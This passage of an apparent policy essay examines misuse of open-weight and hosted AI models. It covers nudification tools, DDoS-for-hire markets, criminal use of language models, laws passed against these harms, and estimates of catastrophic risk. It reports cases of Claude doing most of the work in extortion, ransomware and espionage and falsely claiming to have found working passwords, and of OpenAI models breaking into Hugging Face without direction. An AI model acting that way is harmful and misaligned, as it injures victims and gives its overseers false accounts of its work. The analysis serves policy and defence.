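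The National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people in Britain who looked for DDoS services that using them was a crime. The adverts' effect vanished shortly after they stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

Adverts of this kind might put off people who are curious about nudification, particularly teenagers who don't realise how serious it is. The adverts would not reach the many customers who go straight to a site's address.

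Some effects do not appear in attack counts. The National Crime Agency also set up fake DDoS services that warned visitors after they registered. The sites attracted only about 7,000 visits in two months, but forum members began to suspect that other sites were traps too. Vu and colleagues found that users were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and that several operators had left the market.

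The police seem to have drawn similar conclusions. An operation by 21 countries in April 2026 closed 53 web addresses and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Europol called this the "prevention phase" of its campaign. No one appears to have measured its effect yet.

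The market still exists. In September 2026, the US Justice Department seized the website of NightmareStresser, after seizing another of its addresses in 2022. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that the service had more than 550,000 users and that court documents linked it to hundreds of attacks between the two seizures.

These findings may not apply to other forms of cybercrime either. In slides about their study, Collier and colleagues wrote that interventions work in the DDoS market and called this "unusual". DDoS services, like nudification sites, have to advertise openly to reach unskilled customers, which makes them easy to find. A gang that breaks into banks doesn't have to advertise.

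The slides also recommended targeting the people who manage the services' servers, because the work is tedious and low-status and needs moderate technical skill. AI may undermine that advice, since operators won't need to find people willing to do routine server administration if an agent can do it.

### How criminals use language models

Criminals can use altered open-weight models, which hobbyists already supply for other reasons, or try to misuse hosted ones. Lin and colleagues provide some evidence of what people want from the altered models. They identified 11,598 such models, of which the makers described 413 as being for offensive cybersecurity and 3,446 as being for sexual role-play. Of the 52 websites running on such models, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

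The same researchers collected 16,106 listings from criminal forums. Only 32 were about these models, and 20 of those promoted finished applications.

This suggests that altered models were a small part of the criminal trade when Lin and colleagues collected their data. But this is weak evidence of how many criminals used them, because someone running a model at home has no reason to mention it on a forum. Advertisers on these forums also have a reason to exaggerate. Open-weight models have become much more capable since then, so criminals may now find them more useful.

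The evidence about hosted models comes mostly from their developers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. It also reported that someone who seemed unable to write working ransomware without help had used Claude to develop several versions, which he sold to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. The second case is cybercrime-as-a-service in which an AI model did much of the development, and it suggests that models could increase the number of sellers as well as customers.

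In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

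The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic published few technical details that others could check. Even if the model did 80% to 90% of the work, that figure doesn't measure how difficult the work was, and people still chose the targets.

Anthropic was able to detect the campaign, close the accounts and warn the targets because the attackers were using its computers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have seen the campaign. The public record therefore contains many more cases of hosted misuse than of open-weight misuse, whichever is actually more common.

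### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. That gap is short, given that people can keep using a released model indefinitely.

The strongest hosted models can already carry out serious attacks. In the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them. If the four-to-seven-month gap applied to such attacks, an open-weight model could carry out a similar one between November 2026 and February 2027.

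It might take longer, because tests mostly use short, well-defined tasks, and a model that is close behind on those may be further behind on an operation that takes days. An attacker would also have to pay for the computing to run many copies of a large model. But attackers can cause harm with a model weaker than the best, as long as it is good enough to use against poorly defended targets, of which there are many.

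De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that attacks become harder to trace to a particular model once its weights are public. He proposes controlling specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing code to exploit critical flaws, instead of restricting whole models.

That would not affect most releases, but it is difficult because developers don't yet know how to remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to repair software (see the earlier discussion of training data).

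### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Many people in computer security argue that open release helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Both can use the skill of finding flaws, and defenders have some advantages. A software company can examine its own code before anyone else sees it, run the tests openly, pay for far more computing than most criminals can, and send every customer the fix. De Gregorio adds that AI can help organisations notice unusual activity on their networks and respond to it faster.

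Open-weight models have particular benefits for defenders. A hospital or a government department may be unwilling to send details of its network to an outside company, but can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Small security firms and researchers in poorer countries can also use these models without depending on the policies of a few American companies.

People on the other side of the dispute point out that a defender has to protect everything because an attacker needs only one way in. Many organisations install updates late, and some industrial and medical equipment is so old that no updates exist for it. A published update can also help attackers, who can use it to find the flaw it fixes. De Gregorio acknowledges that automated monitoring can produce more false alarms than staff can investigate. Updates also don't protect people who are deceived by a phone call from a cloned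 voice.

The two sides are often talking about different organisations. A large cloud company might start using a new hosted model on the day it comes out and fix the flaws it finds within a month, well before an open-weight model catches up four to seven months after the release. A small water utility that updates its systems once a year would face attackers with the new ability before it had installed fixes that had been available for months.

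If this is right, the gap between hosted and open-weight models helps organisations defend themselves only if they use the time. It would help more if developers gave defenders early access and vendors delivered updates automatically to customers with no security staff. There is little direct evidence on how quickly ordinary organisations are improving with AI, so claims that attackers or defenders are winning overall are hard to check.

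Victims of nudification have no equivalent of a software update, so nudification is no guide to how well defenders can respond to cyber misuse. Someone who assumed that the two work the same way would underestimate what cyber defenders can do.

### Mass crime and a single attack on infrastructure

The lesson about intermediaries from nudification applies well to mass cybercrime. Most of the harm comes from large numbers of people who depend on a service, so making the service inconvenient reduces the number of victims. In the DDoS evidence, measures that interrupt income seem to do more lasting damage to these services than arrests, action against the largest services works best, and the effect fades unless the measures continue. Banks can also stop a fraudulent transfer before the victim loses the money, which has no equivalent in nudification.

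The lesson also applies to some attacks on infrastructure. In May 2021, criminals using a rented ransomware service attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US east coast. The pipeline was shut for about five days, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in Bitcoin, and US authorities later recovered about $2.3 million of it. The attackers wanted money and depended on a criminal supplier, so action against that supplier might have prevented the attack.

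A government that wants to shut down another country's power grid does not depend on criminal services. It employs its own hackers, can write its own tools, and does not need to advertise or collect a ransom. Closing every DDoS and ransomware service in the world would barely affect it. There are also few such attackers, so a measure that deterred 40% of cybercriminals could leave the chance of this attack almost unchanged if none of them worked for that government.

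Payment companies and web hosts can therefore do little against a determined saboteur. The most useful measures are those the target can take itself, such as installing updates, keeping the computers that control machinery off the internet, and training staff to run the plant by hand if those computers fail. These measures work whether the attacker uses a hosted model, an open-weight one or none at all, and a pipeline or power company can start on them before the next model comes out.

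## How long did lawmakers take to act, and would they be faster on graver risks?

Unlike a pipeline company, people whose photographs end up on a nudification site mostly can't protect themselves without a new law, so they depend on lawmakers, who were slow. The EU's ban on nudification systems took effect on 2 December 2026, more than seven years after DeepNude. Some people argue that if the law came so late for a harm with visible victims, it will come later still for a biological or cyber disaster. That forecast depends on when one starts counting and which law one counts to.

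### From DeepNude to the EU ban

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2019 | Press coverage makes DeepNude notorious |
| 1 July 2019 | Virginia extends its law against sharing intimate images to falsified ones |
| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force, with a list of banned practices that omits nudification |
| 19 May 2025 | President Trump signs the Take It Down Act |
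| June 2025 | The UK passes an offence of creating or requesting intimate images without consent, but does not bring it into force |
| Late December 2025 to early January 2026 | Grok undresses women on request on X |
| 6 February 2026 | The UK offence takes effect |
| 19 May 2026 | US platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU's legislators sign the ban on nudification systems |
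| 2 December 2026 | The EU ban takes effect |

Virginia's law came only five days after DeepNude became notorious because legislators were already responding to face-swap videos, which had circulated since 2017. The law punished people who shared the images. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that English law also covered sharing before creation, so until February 2026 someone in England could legally make and keep a sexual fake of an adult. Lawmakers then turned from the people who used the tools to the platforms and the tools' suppliers.

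### The Grok episode

xAI added an image generator to Grok in 2025, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. At the end of the year, when X users began telling it to undress women, the results appeared publicly under the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, or roughly 190 a minute.

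That figure is an extrapolation from a sample of 20,000 images, and it includes people in swimwear and underwear, some of whom may have consented. The Independent's *What to know about UK legal changes* referred only to "thousands" of images that undressed people without consent. The true number of victims probably lies between the two, but even at the lower figure, the abuse took place in public on one of the world's largest social networks.

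Governments responded within days. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Hancock (2026) pointed out in *International Regulators Draw The Line On AI-Generated Explicit Imagery* that these regulators were using powers they already had.

Britain already had a suitable offence on the statute book, but ministers had not brought it into force. They signed the necessary order on 15 January, and the offence took effect after the standard 21 days, according to The Independent's *Legislation to ban non-consensual sexual images signed amid Grok AI backlash*. The government had left victims without this protection for more than seven months, although bringing it into force took a signed order and three weeks.

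Ministers also promised to criminalise the supply of nudification tools, through a bill that is now the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Some of the Act's other offences, on violent and incestuous pornography, applied from 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The EU already had a bill to which it could conveniently add a nudification ban. In November 2025, before the Grok episode, the European Commission had proposed amendments to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. Parliament and the member states added the ban during negotiations. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue, for *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), that he wanted to ban the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms.

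### What the delays measure

| From | To | Delay | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude becomes notorious | EU ban takes effect | 7 years 5 months | Time from the first widely reported tool to a binding ban on such tools |
| Stable Diffusion's release | EU ban takes effect | 4 years 3 months | Time from the release that made misuse cheap to the same ban |
| Stable Diffusion's release | Take It Down Act signed | 2 years 9 months | Time from the same release to a US federal law against publishing the images |
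| Grok episode begins | EU ban takes effect | 11 months | Time from a scandal to a new rule that authorities can enforce |
| Grok episode begins | UK offence takes effect | Under 6 weeks | Time needed to activate a law that Parliament had already passed |

The longest delay, counted from DeepNude's release, exaggerates how slow lawmakers were. DeepNude was one crude program that its makers withdrew within days, and few legislators would have written a statute about it. Counting from Stable Diffusion's release is fairer, but the scale of the abuse became clear only in 2023, when Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to nudification services. Counted from then, the delay was a little over three years.

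The 11 months are a better guide to how quickly the EU can act under pressure, though the conditions were favourable. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, just over four months after the episode began, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Almost five of the 11 months passed between signature and the date the ban took effect. If the simplification package had not already been under negotiation, the Commission would have had to draft a separate proposal first.

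None of these figures includes enforcement. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, cites a finding by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities that should enforce the AI Act. That left nobody there to impose its fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

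### What moved lawmakers, and what slowed them

Nudification sites had tens of millions of monthly visitors for more than two years before the EU banned them. Grok used the same kind of technology, but one well-known company was responsible for it. Its victims also included people ministers knew, among them Swedish deputy prime minister Ebba Busch, the Princess of Wales and a 14-year-old actress. Regulators could write to xAI, fine X and threaten to block it. They have no such company to pursue when an anonymous operator uses a dozen web addresses or a hobbyist publishes an adapter.

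Sympathetic victims also helped produce the Take It Down Act. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make nude images of her in October 2023, and she campaigned for the bill with her mother. Congress passed it about ten months after its introduction, with two dissenting votes in the House.

Lawmakers spent much of the drafting effort on definitions. A single paragraph in the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines realism, lists the body parts covered, and exempts clothing try-on apps, medical images and edits that do not increase exposure. These limits protect lawful uses, but they also exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are not visible. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, as Busch's did. Such images helped bring about the ban, but it would not seem to cover them unless they exposed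 more than the label "bikini" suggests.

Free speech objections were a second obstacle. Elon Musk called the British government "fascist" and accused it of trying to suppress speech, according to The Independent's *Creating non-consensual sexual images to become illegal amid Grok AI backlash*. In the United States, civil liberties groups supported the aim of the Take It Down Act but warned that people could use its 48-hour removal rule to get lawful material taken down. The EU's legislators addressed such objections in advance by limiting the ban to realistic depictions of identifiable people and requiring only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose tools.

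Jurisdiction also slowed action, and it still limits what the laws achieve. xAI's restrictions of 14 January blocked certain edits only in places where they were illegal. News Ghana's *Britain Criminalises AI Generated Sexual Images This Week* reported that an American congresswoman threatened to have the United States sanction Britain after hearing it might ban X. Smaller operators respond by leaving. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reported that after Australia's online safety regulator issued a warning in September 2025, a British company behind three popular services blocked Australian users, who had been making about 100,000 visits a month. The block helped Australians but did not protect people in other countries.

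The EU also had no quicker way to ban the tools than amending the AI Act. Lagodinsky told Euronews (2026) that "legislative processes are much slower than innovation", and mentioned the Commission's power to add technologies to those the Act treats as risky. But that power covers only the list of high-risk uses, and adding a prohibited practice requires an amendment by Parliament and the member states.

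### Laws on the graver dangers

Making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network is already a serious crime in most countries. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972, and the United States has had a federal law against computer intrusion since 1986. Most legislatures would not have to decide whether these acts should be illegal, as Britain had to with nudification in 2025.

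Some of these laws also came late. Aum Shinrikyo killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto, Japan, in June 1994, but Japan did not make it a crime to produce or possess the chemical until April 1995, a month after the Tokyo attack. About eight months after the 2001 anthrax letters, the US Congress required every laboratory holding the most dangerous pathogens to register. Legislators can act on weapons within a year of an attack, roughly as fast as the EU acted after Grok.

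Rules for developers of advanced models are an important exception, because lawmakers adopted them before any catastrophe. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California enacted its law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also adopted rules. The EU's duties began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which is almost exactly the time between Stable Diffusion and the Take It Down Act. Both starting points are somewhat arbitrary, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that lawmakers always need a disaster before they act.

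Lawmakers acted early but settled for modest rules. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down models under their control. The law he signed a year later mainly requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state.

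The EU goes further by requiring providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to assess and reduce dangers that include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Many follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes one of the code's commitments, which is to decide who within the company oversees risk, owns it, monitors it and provides assurance, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. This suits a company with a management board, but a hobbyist who alters models at home has no departments to divide these roles among.

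The EU's 2026 package is mixed evidence about lawmakers' priorities. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, while Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) noted growing concern about Anthropic's Mythos and hacking. But the postponed rules mostly concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the dates for general-purpose models' core duties did not change. The American rules on DNA orders are a clearer case of delay on a grave risk. The White House meant to replace the existing framework in 90 days but took about 18 months.

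### Who the rules reach

| Rules | Open-weight releases | People who modify them |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Covered if a system is meant for the abuse, or if the abuse is foreseeable without major technical changes and safeguards are inadequate | Suppliers of systems meant for the abuse are covered, but private use falls mainly to national criminal law |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Covered | Covered only for very large modifications |
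| California and New York laws | Covered above a computing threshold | Barely covered, because the main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million |

The scope of the nudification ban depends on the phrase "without requiring significant technical modification". Switching off a filter like the one in Stable Diffusion 1.x would hardly count as significant, so a developer who released such a system today would probably have to do more. It is less clear whether adding an adapter counts. A hobbyist can train one in about 15 minutes, which suggests a minor change, but the adapter gives the model an ability it lacked. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times, and the final version may settle the question.

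The EU's legislators anticipated open releases. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. That could mean adding a filter to a hosted tool within days, but little more than making the next version safer if thousands of people have already saved the weights. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) adds that the AI Act's duties on users do not apply to private individuals acting for purely personal purposes. People who make these images on the forums may therefore fall outside the ban and be subject instead to whatever criminal law their own country has.

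The EU does not exempt open-source models with systemic risk, so for biological and cyber risks, open-weight models fall under the same main duties as hosted ones. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Some important models fall below both thresholds. Outside estimates put DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight language model from December 2024, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10^24. The Commission can classify a general-purpose model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, but a genome model such as Evo 2 may not count as general-purpose.

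People who modify released models mostly escape the duties the EU places on providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. For a model at the EU threshold, that is more than Evo 2's entire training needed. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount, as does the fine-tuning that restored what developers had filtered out of the protein models. Anyone who modifies a model to help a terrorist commits a crime, but most hobbyists do it for other reasons.

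The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model with systemic risk. That would end public access to a hosted model, but for a model with open weights it would stop official downloads without removing the copies people have already saved.

### A few months' warning

Lawmakers get some notice because the most capable models are usually hosted, and open-weight developers match them later. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated the gap at a few months. This agrees fairly well with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

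Such estimates generally compare scores on standard tests, so the gap in dangerous abilities could be longer. Notice can also begin before a hosted model's release, because developers test their models internally first. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos because of its own test results.

Suppose an open-weight model matches a hosted model's dangerous ability five months after that ability first appears. If lawmakers began work the day it appeared and took 11 months, as they did after Grok, the open model would have been public for six months when the law took effect. The longer delays were about ten times the five months open developers would need to catch up. The UK's six weeks would be fast enough, but the UK could act that quickly only because the law already existed.

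Authorities can therefore act within the gap only if legislators have already given them the power and said what would trigger it, such as a result on an agreed test. NTIA recommended something similar in 2024, when it advised the US government to collect evidence and prepare to act rather than restrict open weights at that time.

A trigger of this kind would be hard to write. Most people recognise a nude image at sight, yet the EU needed a long paragraph to define one. Specialists still disagree about how much help for a novice biologist is too much. In the United States, the trigger could also face a First Amendment challenge, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech. Whether that protection extends to model weights is unsettled.

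### Will the law be late again?

The forecast is already partly wrong on paper, because criminal law covers the graver acts and several jurisdictions regulate the largest developers. Those developers are few and well known, so they are easier to supervise than hundreds of nudification sites.

The forecast seems more likely to hold for people who modify models and for small specialised models. Current rules barely cover them, and no event has prompted lawmakers to revisit those rules. A scandal would probably be harder to trace to them than the Grok episode was to xAI, because someone who builds on an altered model may not know who altered it.

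Cyber misuse will probably give lawmakers opportunities for reform. It already has many victims, and when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies were named. Lawmakers can watch such incidents, pass a rule, see how attackers respond and amend it. They learned about nudification in roughly this way. The first laws punished people for sharing images, and the EU began to regulate the tools only after it was clear that earlier measures had not affected their supply. Even a law passed years late could protect people from later attacks.

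With an engineered pathogen, the first clear sign of failure might be an outbreak. Lawmakers would then probably act within months, as they did in 1995 and 2001, but the new law would not help people already infected. Lawmakers also have fewer chances to learn whether a rule written in advance works. The computing thresholds, for example, were a reasonable guess about where danger would lie, but no real attack has tested them.

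When harm isn't visible, mandatory incident reports are the best available substitute for alerting lawmakers. California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours. These reports could reveal near misses that would otherwise stay inside a company. But developers can report only what they learn about, and they don't see most use of downloaded models.

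## What can a common harm say about a catastrophe that has not happened?

Incident reports can reveal near misses, but regulators and developers still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is before one happens. People often use nudification to make that judgment because it is so well documented. They can overrate it by treating a common harm as strong evidence that a rare one is coming. They can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the danger is small because several years have passed without a catastrophe.

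### Four conditions for a catastrophe

Suppose someone uses an altered open-weight model to start a deadly epidemic. That can happen only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What has to happen | Evidence from nudification |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | Altered copies of a capable model are available | Strong, because altered image models spread quickly and survived deletion |
| Intent | Somebody able to use a copy wants to cause mass death | Almost none, because customers want sexual images |
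| Help | The model supplies something that person lacks | Little, because an image model makes the finished product |
| Completion | The remaining steps succeed | None, because nudification has no difficult steps left |

The probability of the whole route is the product of the four probabilities, each of which assumes that the conditions above it hold. As an invented example, suppose someone who has never heard of nudification estimates the probabilities over the next ten years as 0.7 for circulation, 0.2 for intent, 0.1 for help and 0.1 for completion. The product is 0.14%. If they then read about Stable Diffusion and Civitai and raise circulation to 0.98, the product rises to 0.196%, which is 1.4 times as high.

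Because no probability can exceed 1, evidence about a single condition can multiply the total probability by at most one divided by that condition's earlier probability. If the probability of circulation is 0.7, the limit is about 1.43. At 0.98 it is about 1.02, so another hundred studies of nudification websites would barely change the estimate.

The effect is larger for someone who started out more sceptical about circulation. If they had put it at 0.1, the same evidence would raise their total almost tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.196%, which is the figure the first person reached. The evidence therefore removes disagreement about circulation but not any disagreement about the other conditions. Few people can have been that sceptical, since strangers were copying software and films long before 2022.

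Nudification may also provide a little evidence about help. Operators turned difficult models into websites that anyone could use, and someone might do the same for a model that gives laboratory advice. If this possibility raised the estimate of help from 0.1 to 0.12, the total would rise by another fifth. A laboratory trial that raised the estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 would multiply the total by five. The precedent is more informative for cyber misuse, because a model can carry out many of the remaining steps itself.

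A near-certain condition still matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. Keeping the weights private would reduce the probability of circulation from 0.98 to nearly zero, barring theft, and the product of the probabilities would fall with it. This applies only to misuse through circulating weights, since an attacker might misuse a hosted model or use no model at all.

### Where the chain can mislead

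Multiplying probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Dividing a project into ten steps and giving each an even chance of success produces an overall chance of about 0.1%, but the steps may not be independent. A group with the patience to find, alter and test a model probably also has the patience to repeat a failed experiment, so its chance at each later step is better than an average person's.

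The number of steps an attack requires also affects who is most likely to carry it out. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a population in which weak actors far outnumber powerful ones and everyone must complete a series of steps. In the model, any attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

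An AI model that removed steps could therefore make would-be attackers with few resources the main concern. As Montague (2023) points out, Sandberg and Nelson noted that their conclusion might not hold if one step were much harder than the rest. The trial with 153 beginners suggests that steps do vary in difficulty, since far more of them managed to grow cells than to assemble DNA. If a model can't help with the hardest step, removing the easy ones changes little.

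Evidence about intent has to come from sources other than nudification. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that the users in the five biological cases Anthropic reported in September had hidden their countries. This is more relevant to intent than any number of nudified images, but it is still ambiguous. Anthropic does not offer Claude everywhere, so a scientist with a legitimate project in an unsupported country would also have a reason to hide their location.

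### What four quiet years show

Nobody has caused a catastrophe with a released model in the four years since Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but this does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

If catastrophes happen at random at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on r at the rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing none. Solving e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the limit is three divided by the number of years. After four years without a catastrophe, the limit is 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, not an estimate of the rate. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, but the record alone is not enough to rule it out.

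| True rate a year | Chance of four quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98.8% |
| 1.5% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 67.0% |
| 75% | 5.0% |

The top two rows are close to biosecurity experts' forecasts. Someone who thought annual rates of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely in 2022 should now give the lower rate a probability of 51%. Ruling out a rate above 0.3% with the same confidence as in the table would take a thousand years without a catastrophe.

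The record rules out the claim that released models have made mass killing anywhere near as easy as nudification. If they had, there would have been many attacks by now. Even at an average of two catastrophes a year, the chance of four years without one would be about 0.03%.

Longer records give tighter limits. The essay *Exaggerating the risks part 13* relays the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that humanity's long survival is incompatible with a natural extinction risk above 0.1% a century. The rule gives the same limit for a species about 300,000 years old, because three divided by 300,000 is 0.001% a year, or 0.1% a century. Binder's 35-year record of chemical, biological and similar attacks, none of them catastrophic, gives a limit of about 8.6% a year, far above most forecasts.

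All these limits assume a constant rate, which is a poor assumption for AI. Most of the four years passed before any model did well on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. If only the most recent year is relevant, the limit rises to three catastrophes a year, which is almost useless as a limit. A rising rate is also easy to miss. If it had been 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% in successive years, there would still have been an 86% chance of no catastrophe in those four years, and the rate for the fifth year would be 16% if the doubling continued.

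The older record of bioterrorism has a similar weakness. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and argues that many people would be motivated to attempt it if the technology were widely available. If so, the past rate is a poor guide to a future in which AI has removed those limits. However, the historical counts offer little support for the claim about motivation.

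The four years without a catastrophe set a weak limit on how often catastrophes happen and no limit on how bad one would be. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. An insurer can estimate the rate of events and the size of losses from past claims, but with no claims it has no data on size.

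### The marginal-risk school

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is the most influential attempt to compare misuses of open models. It argues that we should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with existing technology or a hosted model. Whether someone could misuse the model is not a good enough test, since people can also misuse a search engine.

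Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, the risk that already exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of the analyses incomplete.

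They also worked through two examples themselves. For nudification and other altered sexual images, they found "considerable marginal risk", because open models could reproduce a specific person, non-experts could use them easily, and anyone could bypass the safeguards. They thought it was infeasible to stop the underlying models from spreading, but that a crackdown on models tailored for abuse was feasible and warranted.

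They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the same models, and no one was known to have used an open model successfully for this purpose. On biology, they noted that the information an open model gave about dangerous pathogens was already online, and that two recent studies had found models gave no significant advantage over the internet.

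NTIA adopted the same test later in 2024 and called the marginal cyber risk "unclear". On weapons, it wanted researchers to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, and to compare altering an open model with jailbreaking a closed one.

The finding on images has held up well, and later counts of websites, adapters and victims all support it. The finding on cyber misuse has held up less well. Kapoor and colleagues said this finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The Hugging Face break-in and the short lag of open-weight models both put that assumption in doubt. But most documented misuse still involves hosted models, so the evidence that open release adds to cyber risk remains indirect.

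"Insufficient evidence" still fairly describes what is known about real biological attacks, but test results have become more worrying, as Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5 show.

Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study does not show that a risk is low. Readers can easily miss this and treat missing evidence as reassurance, which is the same mistake as treating quiet years as reassurance. The method can also miss a series of small increases in risk, which Wallace and colleagues warned about. Ten releases that each added 15% to the risk would together multiply it by about four. The method is still the right way to assess what one release adds, but somebody also has to track the total risk.

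### Early warning or distraction?

Other people treat image abuse as an early warning, most clearly Stephen Casper in a talk and in the agenda on open-weight risks that he co-wrote. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues likewise cite altered image generators and language models retrained for harmful tasks in one passage about open models, and describe technical protections for such models as immature.

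The warning was right about circulation. People began abusing open video generators after image generators, and hobbyists have published thousands of language models without refusals. Its claims about intent and completion remain untested, because nobody has publicly reported a biological attack that relied on an altered model. Some people who want early action now cite evidence closer to biology. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) points to viruses that scientists recently made with AI and calls for layers of defence before the ability to make weapons becomes undeniable.

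A third group thinks attention is going to the wrong danger, though its members disagree about which danger deserves more. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether talk of human extinction is partly a distraction from unpopular issues such as the concentration of wealth and the use of natural resources. She says she doesn't know. Campaigners against nudification could similarly complain that discussions of their subject turn too quickly to pandemics.

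In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni thinks the fixation on AI-made pandemics draws attention away from more obvious threats. He quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who wrote the risk-chain paper with Sandberg. They argue that the field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Comparisons with nudification may add to this imbalance by leading people to imagine many unskilled users.

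Nobody seems to have tested whether one concern crowds out another. Recent legislation gives little sign of it. The EU and the United States both acted on sexual deepfakes in 2025 and 2026, while the EU and several American states were adopting rules for the most capable models. This doesn't show how much attention either effort would have received without the other. Hersman and Nelson's point is easier to support, since insiders and states already have much of what the lone novice lacks.

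### What experts forecast

Neither nudification nor the years without a catastrophe can provide a probability, so the remaining option is to ask people who know the field. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The tournament ended the month before ChatGPT was released.

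The main study since then is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates assuming various hypothetical results.

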